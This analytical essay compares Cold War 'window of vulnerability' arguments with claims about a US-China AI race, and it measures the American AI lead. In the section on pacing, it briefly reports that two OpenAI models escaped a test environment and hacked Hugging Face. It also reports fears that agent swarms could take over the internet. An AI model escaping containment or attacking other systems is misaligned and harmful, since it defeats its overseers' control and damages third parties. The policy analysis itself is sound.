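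NSC-68 warned in 1950 that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. It described the United States as the declining power, since the country had just lost its nuclear monopoly, and considered the option of starting a war before the Soviets caught up. It rejected that option partly because an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

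In November 1957, a month after the launch of Sputnik, the Gaither Committee told President Eisenhower that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs by 1959. Nitze helped write this report too. By September 1961, American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers.

All three dates passed without a Soviet attack on the United States, but this does not show that Soviet leaders ignored three opportunities. After the Korean War began in June 1950, American military spending more than tripled, so supporters of NSC-68 could say that the country had removed the danger in time. In 1959 the Soviet Union did not have the missiles, so it had no such opportunity. Johnson's history is better evidence that Americans exaggerated Soviet capabilities than that Soviet leaders would have passed up a real chance.

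### What Soviet planners were preparing for

Soviet leaders had a long dispute, known as the "small civil war," over their missile force for the 1970s. According to Podvig, they could either keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which would have been useful only in a first strike, or pay for missiles that could survive one. They chose to put missiles with multiple warheads in hardened silos. They planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stop adding more. American intelligence expected growth to continue and predicted about 10,000 by 1988.

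The Soviets also worked hard to be able to fire missiles after an attack had begun. The new missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear explosion near their silos. Between 1977 and 1979, engineers used underground nuclear tests to see how well missile bodies, warheads and electronics withstood radiation, and the results led them to redesign the guidance systems at great expense.

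Podvig treats all this as evidence that the Soviets were preparing to retaliate. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a country planning to strike first would also want hardened silos. In Nitze's scenario, for example, the Soviets needed a large reserve that could survive American fire.

The Soviet decision to shelve a guided warhead is stronger evidence. Between 1978 and 1980, engineers flight-tested a warhead that used radar to steer itself to its target. Planners considered putting 19 on a single SS-18-class missile, but they shelved the project in 1980. A later version had an expected CEP of 80 to 130 meters. At that accuracy, by the formula used earlier for Minuteman silos, two half-megaton warheads per silo would destroy about 97 percent of the silos. A government that wanted to destroy silos in the early 1980s would have had a strong reason to continue the project.

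In the early 1990s John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Podvig says the senior officers' testimony strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike capability. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale and repeatedly asked his defense minister whether it was really only an exercise. Retired officers may well remember their old plans as more defensive than they were, but Soviet decisions about weapons support the same view.

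The Soviets did not necessarily intend to wait for the first blow. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review since released in part, Soviet military writers consistently held that whichever side launched a massed nuclear attack first would have an overwhelming advantage. In exercises, Soviet forces regularly struck just before an imminent NATO attack. This doctrine of preemption made Soviet leaders most dangerous when they feared an attack, whereas the Committee worried about what they would do when they were confident.

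### The Soviet Union's own window

Soviet leaders had some reason to be afraid, because their missiles were becoming vulnerable too. As Nitze had noted, the Soviet Union relied much more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States did. Experts usually estimated the MX's CEP at about 100 meters. The same formula gives one 300-kiloton MX warhead about an 85 percent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 1,500 psi, the strongest the Soviets had. Nearly all of the remaining 15 percent is the chance that the weapon malfunctions. Von Hippel concludes that the MX, which entered service in 1986, and the Trident II, which entered service in 1990, created the kind of window of vulnerability for the Soviet Union that Americans had feared for themselves.

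The other Soviet forces were in worse condition than their American counterparts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the Soviets kept no bombers ready for immediate takeoff and that only 15 to 18 percent of their missile submarines were normally at sea or on the way to their stations. About 95 percent of the silo-based missiles, however, were ready to launch within minutes.

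The Board estimated that after a surprise American attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military objectives, or about 1,500. That would still have been far more than enough to destroy every large American city. If Soviet planners found this inadequate, they made Nitze's mistake of comparing their surviving forces with a war plan instead of asking whether any American president would risk 1,500 nuclear explosions.

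### Launching before the warheads land

The United States found a cheaper answer to silo vulnerability than the MX. On 1 October 1979 the Pentagon added an option to its nuclear war plan, called launch under attack, to fire the Minuteman force after warning of a Soviet attack but before the first warhead landed. In the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

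William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have the option withdrawn. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show whether the silos were under attack. He also pointed out that many American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. A month later, on 9 November, the American warning center mistakenly reported a Soviet attack. In 1970 Nitze himself had called such a policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, although he conceded that Minuteman's vulnerability might force the country into it.

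Launching on warning probably would not have worked. In 1981 Pentagon analysts considered an attack in which Soviet submarine missiles would strike the American command system just three and a half minutes after the first one left the water. They found no combination of equipment and procedures that would let the United States assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Reagan's nuclear directive, NSDD-13, stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching after a warning, but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it might do.

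Even an unreliable option to launch American missiles before Soviet warheads arrived could deter an attack, and some Soviet officials had assumed for years that the United States would use it. Georgy Arbatov, head of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told an American official during the first Nixon administration that both sides would empty their silos on warning. The chief Soviet negotiator at SALT raised the same possibility in April 1970. They may have been trying to influence American policy, but their remarks suggest that an attack looked less attractive to Moscow than Nitze's calculations implied.

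Each government protected its missiles partly by preparing to launch them quickly, which left less time to find out whether an attack was real and raised the risk of war by mistake. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer quoted by von Hippel, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the two most frightening false alarms. The rules allowed them three, and they were fired. By the late 1970s American intelligence believed that 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes. The Pentagon described launch under attack as an interim measure, but it remains in American war plans today.

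### The war scare

The Board reviewed a period when, in its view, Soviet leaders came to fear an American first strike. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for war. He made warning of a surprise attack the agency's highest priority. The intelligence-gathering effort was called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

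VRYAN was also the name of a computer model that the KGB began developing in the mid-1970s to compare the two countries' strength. The model fixed the United States' combined military, economic and political power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The designers regarded 40 as the critical threshold, and according to one report to American intelligence, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of falling below it.

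An attack triggered by a falling score would have been preventive, and the model is about as close as any government has come to building the theory of preventive war into a computer program. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had contingency plans based on the model, and the model was apparently not connected to any military plan. Soviet leaders did not attack, even though they believed they were in decline and their own analysts had given them an index of it. That supports Lebow, though the score reportedly never reached the threshold.

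The KGB's way of collecting evidence made the fear worse. Moscow required officers in NATO capitals to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Many officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 they sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise they had read about in a British newspaper. Moscow praised another of their reports, about a local blood donor campaign.

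From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and stopped all flights there except intelligence missions, probably to have more aircraft ready. It also moved nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it could not tell how worried they were. American intelligence saw no sign of the general mobilization that it expected before a major war.

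In May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts dismissed the Soviet statements about war as propaganda. The Board thought they had been far too sure. Its own case relied partly on information the analysts had lacked, including reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who later defected to Britain. The Board called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. In a 2020 article based on Warsaw Pact archives, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles rejected the idea that Able Archer nearly caused a war.

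The Board's advice is sound even if Miles is right. It wanted analysts to estimate both the probability of each explanation and the damage from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation and still advised against provocative exercises, because ignoring a real Soviet fear might have led to war. Members of the Committee had used similar reasoning to argue for new missiles. But the two precautions conflict, because new missiles that may deter a confident rival can also alarm a frightened one.

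### What the American build-up caused

The dates give little support to the argument that the build-up closed the window before Soviet leaders could use it. The first MX arrived in 1986, when the years of supposed danger were nearly over. Supporters of the build-up would also need evidence that Soviet leaders had considered exploiting the window and then given up the idea, but Podvig found nothing in the Soviet documents to suggest that a first strike was ever an objective.

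Critics have the opposite problem when they blame the build-up for Soviet actions that began before it.

| Soviet action | Date | American or NATO action that might explain it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of the Topol mobile ICBM begins | 1977 | First MX missiles enter service | 1986 |
| Topol enters service | 1985 | First MX missiles enter service | 1986 |
| KGB gives warning of a surprise attack top priority | 1981 | Pershing II missiles arrive in West Germany | 1983 |
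| Development of ICBMs accurate to 220 meters begins | 1983 | Reagan announces his missile program | 1981 |
| Work on guided warheads resumes | 1984 | Reagan announces his missile program | 1981 |

Von Hippel describes Soviet mobile missiles as a response to the MX and the Trident II, but the Soviet Union began developing the Topol nine years before the first MX entered service. Soviet designers may have been preparing for the MX, since the U.S. Air Force had been planning it for years. But the designers had been working on mobile missiles since the 1960s, and Podvig says the later programs came about because they recognized that they could harden silos only so far.

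The order of events fits in the last two rows, but that is not enough to show a cause. Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry, which would have kept proposing more accurate missiles whatever the Americans did. If the American program did influence these decisions, it helped produce the missiles that the Committee had mistakenly thought the Soviets already had.

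The evidence of a causal link is better for the Pershing II, a NATO missile that Soviet planners credited with a range of 2,500 kilometers, although its real range was 1,800. In a directive of February 1983, the KGB said that the missile's short flight time would leave very little warning. In 1985 the Soviet missile forces moved their alternate command post from Smolensk to Orenburg, far enough east to be out of the missile's reach. The arms industry's inertia would not explain that move.

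The build-up cannot have been the only source of Soviet fear. By the Board's account, the fear faded during late 1984 and early 1985, although the Pershings were still in place and the MX had not yet arrived. The attack the KGB had expected for more than two years had not come. Two of the officials most suspicious of the United States were also gone, as Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had lost his post as chief of the general staff and Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov had died in December 1984. The Soviet Union had already agreed to resume arms talks without its earlier condition that the Pershings be removed.

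## Which windows are claimed in the AI race?

The Americans who warned of a window of vulnerability thought their country was about to fall behind, whereas most people who now claim a window in AI live in the United States, which is ahead. They worry that the United States will lose or waste its lead over China before AI becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between the two. An AI lead is the time by which one country's or company's best systems are ahead of a rival's.

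Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Several of the claims also depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors and so speed up their own development.

The claims differ mainly in what their proponents want the United States to do. Some want it to press ahead and make its lead permanent, and others mostly want to keep China from taking the lead. Since the summer of 2026, some industry leaders have wanted to use part of the lead to slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for all three positions.

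### Pressing the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early claim in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He wrote in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might have the same effect. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would roughly match the coalition's. But Aschenbrenner was counting years of invention, and the coalition had also built its weapons and trained soldiers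 to use them before the war.

He expected AGI in about 2027, and thought China could compete by building more power plants and stealing American methods. He therefore thought the United States had to secure its AI laboratories before the key breakthroughs leaked "in the next 12-24 months," a period that ended by mid-2026. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models still trail American ones by several months. This is weak evidence against his forecast, although stolen methods might take time to improve Chinese models.

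In Aschenbrenner's account, the window closes when the leader in the AI race has "irreversibly pulled away", whereas the window in the missile debate was supposed to close when new American missiles restored a balance.

Until then he wanted a "healthy lead" of about two years, so the United States could "cash in" parts of it for safety. He gave the example of a six-month delay at a dangerous moment. Such a delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but would be three times as long as a two-month lead.

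Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. This runs into the commitment problem that Fearon described, because China would have to trust a country that was about to become strong enough to ignore its promises. Aschenbrenner dismissed an arms control treaty because he thought the temptation to break out of it would be too great, but he did not apply similar reasoning to the American guarantee.

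In January 2025, Amodei made a more cautious claim with a similar date in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time, and "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

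Amodei called this a possibility, and said less about how the advantage would work. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview the following month, he compared powerful AI to a country of 10 million people who were all Nobel Prize winners in every field. He said it would "presumably" do a lot for national power, and mentioned economic growth, science, intelligence analysis and swarms of drones.

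The Trump administration made winning the race official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. It called for faster permits for data centers, less regulation, exports of American AI to allies and better enforcement of chip controls. But it gave no date by which the United States would have won or lost, and a claim about a window needs such a deadline.

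### Avoiding second place

Other warnings concern what would happen if China took the lead. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter" (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express). In September 2026, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and wrote that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

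People who give these warnings can point to real Chinese strengths. Aschenbrenner noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought Huawei's AI chips were, for the money, only two to three times worse than comparable Nvidia chips. Kumari cites figures showing that Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

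Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow." China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Meanwhile, it would accept models one or two years behind the American ones but put them into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States could.

Not all of these strengths suggest a window. China's advantages in electricity and manufacturing have lasted for years and show no sign of ending on a particular date. They are a reason for the United States to build power plants and factories steadily, but they don't explain why 2027 would be too late. The shortage of Chinese chips could end, but on the ten-year estimate that would happen well after the dates Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave for powerful AI.

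In its AI development plan of July 2017, China's State Council also called AI a major strategic opportunity. It said China should build a first-mover advantage and lead the world in AI by 2030. But it presented AI mainly as a source of growth and national strength, and did not warn that a rival would soon be too far ahead to catch.

Chinese state media have mostly accused Americans of inventing the urgency. China Daily called Amodei's September proposal an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance," according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* in Tom's Hardware. The newspaper also warned that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder for the United States and China to manage the risks together. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes a similar complaint from the Global Times about "technological barriers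 and regulatory monopolies."

Astral Codex Ten infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not accept being a year or two behind. That may be right, but it is an American inference about a rival government, and Americans made confident inferences about Soviet leaders too.

### How chip controls would lengthen a lead

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Developers can usually improve a model by training it on more chips, but the returns diminish steeply. In Amodei's illustration, a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Because each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last, a country with a small fraction of its rival's chips may be only months behind.

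ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If stricter controls halved China's computing power again, the American lead would grow by about another three months.

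IFP also estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. By these figures, stopping distillation would lengthen the lead as much as cutting China's computing power to a quarter. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

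The best argument for chip controls is that large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Amodei pointed out that smugglers might conceal $1 billion of trade but would struggle to conceal $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips worth roughly $1 billion, and he thought some had been smuggled, some bought before Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and some bought while still legal. He saw the controls as a way to keep China from getting millions. The controls also slow China without pushing the United States to go faster, so they can leave the United States more room for caution. Few of the remedies in the missile debate had that advantage.

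The controls work only for a limited time. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, said the question was how long the United States and its allies could control the technology before China learned to make it itself. A ban may shorten that time, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money helps build the Chinese industry.

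Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. It also argued that broad controls cost American companies sales. ChinaTalk doubts the first argument, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements, and because American laboratories can copy the efficient methods that Chinese engineers discover. Even if ChinaTalk is right, the lost sales are still a cost.

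Another difficulty comes from Amodei's own guess that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. If the number of chips needed falls at the same rate, a system that takes a million chips in 2027 would take 250,000 in 2028 and about 62,500 in 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Controls might therefore delay a Chinese system by about two years but could not prevent it. His case depends on the United States gaining something in those two years that China cannot later copy.

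Amodei also took DeepSeek's mixed collection of chips as evidence that the export controls were "actually working and adapting," while Brookings took DeepSeek's success as evidence of their limits. One company's model can hardly settle whether the controls work. The sixteenfold gap in computing power is better evidence for Amodei's view, although it also reflects American companies' much higher spending on data centers.

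### Spending the lead on caution

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

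The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. That distinction helped people with different views to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

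Two months later, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet. He believed "an extra year or two" of research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

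He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with China. But he set the condition that companies in democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Bauschard (2026) calls this condition the "China clause" in *The Race to What?*.

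Under this condition, the lead is too short for what Amodei wanted. In a follow-up essay in November, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Using up the whole lead would therefore give a year at most and leave the two countries level.

Amodei wanted to use the American lead to slow down while also widening it. Kumari reports that he wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese use of foreign data centers and better protection against theft, and that he thought these could widen the lead over three to five years. The New Indian Express complains that he never resolves the tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead. The two aims are compatible in principle, since slowing down restrains American companies and the controls restrain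 Chinese ones. The timing is a bigger problem, because Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within a year and most of the extra lead might arrive after that, much as the MX was due after the Soviet missiles it was supposed to counter.

ChinaTalk gives a reason to think a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than Amodei's condition implies. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by following American models, and American companies hold back each new model six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap between the countries might hardly change. This argument works best for delayed releases, however, and Amodei worried mainly about what companies do with new models before release. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to remove a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

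In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also barred each new frontier model for 14 days from helping to develop its successors, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

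A company that slows down alone has less time than a country does before a rival overtakes it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its place to OpenAI or Google long before any Chinese company caught up, so he wanted a law that would bind all of them.

### What the authors argue and what they assume

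The table applies the five steps of a window claim to each kind of argument. In claims about accidents, the AI systems take the place of the rival.

| Step | Press the lead (Aschenbrenner) | Avoid second place (Trump, Bessent, Amodei) | Slow down (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists or is coming | Argued from the growth of computing power and better methods | Argued from Chinese gains in energy, chips and open models | Argued from the Hugging Face attack and faster AI research |
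| It would work | Argued by analogy with the Gulf War | Mostly assumed, with drones as an example | Estimated, with no calculation given |
| A rival could gain by using it | Argued from the history of dictatorships | Assumed from the nature of the Chinese government | Not needed for an accident; assumed for China |
| The chance is temporary | Argued from the speed of self-improvement | Mostly assumed, often with no date | Argued, with a date 6 to 12 months away |
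| The remedy does more good than harm | Assumes that the winner will spend its lead on safety | Assumes that racing adds less danger than it removes | Partly argued, but the lead may be too short |

Aschenbrenner covers more of the steps than most later speakers. He admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. His last step is the weakest, because a government that believes a few months could decide everything will find it hard to give up six months for safety.

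Amodei gives the fullest account of how the United States should use the extra time. Researchers can run experiments on current models that were impossible in 2023, so a delay would have a practical use. But he is still relying on his own judgment about how much safer a year or two would make the models.

### Who gains from each claim

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing the race. Common limits would help preserve its position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, responded to the November essay by objecting that established companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, and that Amodei had not said who would control the regulators.

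The other claims have beneficiaries too. Chip controls protect American AI companies from Chinese competitors, while Nvidia would sell more chips without the controls. Companies that want cheap power and light regulation benefit when a president says the winner of the race takes everything. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm focused on AGI in the same year he published his essays. China Daily speaks for a government that wants the chips.

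These interests are a reason to check each author's premises, especially those about things only insiders can see, such as how fast AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, but they do not make the premises false. Delaying a model also hurts Anthropic, though a six-week delay hurts it much less than limits on its rivals would help it.

### Objections to the race itself

Bauschard, who accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. It might have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more AI working in its factories, hospitals and vehicles. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something specific to the other, such as disable the other's weapons with a cyberattack that the other cannot counter. Someone still has to mine the minerals and build the drones. This objection applies to the second step, which speakers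 often skip by going straight from a better model to military domination.

He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei fears that AI systems will escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he writes about China. Amodei does mention both possibilities for China, saying that its projects would risk losing control of AI and might dominate democracies if they avoided that. Even so, the more likely a loss of control is, the less a country gains by building such systems first.

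The New Indian Express describes a formal model of the race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two competitors' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome both pause, and in another both race. In a third, both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other to do so. In the last, which Amodei fears, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

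According to the newspaper, the laggard in that model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips. That result must depend on the model's assumptions, because a competitor with too few chips to win has less reason to sprint. But the newspaper fairly concludes that officials who say nothing matters except winning are telling the other side that the prize is enormous, which makes a pause look less attractive to both.

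Astral Codex Ten accepts that the race matters but denies that caution would lose it. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, and argues that with this advantage, the burden of safety rules would be too small to change the outcome. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is convincing for testing and audits, but less so for a slowdown of a year or two.

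### Talks with China

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced further talks on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay but insisted that the United States keep its export controls.

He had suggested four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One middle level was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the SALT agreements. Kumari reports his view that any agreement needs either strong verification or terms so limited that breaking them would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

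The New Indian Express objects that SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, whereas a data center where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside might be able to tell the difference, but Anthropic and OpenAI only promised to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, and each government would have to let the other's inspectors into the laboratories it considers most valuable. A hotline would not require such access or require either country to slow down, and neither would gain much by failing to report an incident.

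## How large is the AI lead, and can it be measured?

Amodei's condition is that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, which is useful only if somebody can say how long that lead is. Recent estimates mostly put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. It is also unclear how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer.

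### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024.

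Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. In May 2026, Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. Epoch's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute drew on outside data and put the lag at four to eight months.

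The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. The two overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but OpenAI and Google have published open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would fall further behind without China losing any ground.

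The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. In a report of 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models.

In July, UK AISI estimated the gap for hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

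The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on that test.

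Estimates published since October fall in a similar range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. It also reports that export controls and the American crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

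| Comparison | Tests | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | General | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields, some tests private | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Two Chinese open models and closed models | Hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
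| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | General | November 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch, cited by Ahmed |

### Turning a score into months

Epoch measures the lag between the countries on a given day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The best American models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it appeared. By late May, the lag had grown to more than six months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrives, so the estimated American lead is smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before the next one.

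A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the difference in scores by the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, and other calculations give about 15. At 15 points a year, a 5-point difference is a lag of four months, and an error of 2 points in the difference changes the lag by almost seven weeks.

By this method, the eight-point gap between open and closed models corresponds to more than six months, not four. The gap's 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to about five and a half to nine months.

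Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, because they used a lenient rule. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

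Small revisions to the scores can change the measured lag as much as the choice of rule does. In Epoch's table for the two countries, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3. That put it seven and a half months behind, because o3 came out in April. Although neither model had changed, the difference in Epoch's May 2026 table is only 0.8 points. The one-point rule treats that as a tie, which reduces the lag to less than six months.

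The number of months a point represents also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Eight points used to take about a year and now take about half a year. China could therefore stay the same number of points behind while its lag in months halved.

Percentages are even less useful. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, a gap of eight points out of 158 is 5 percent, but that percentage is arbitrary because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to less than 1 percent without changing any model's performance.

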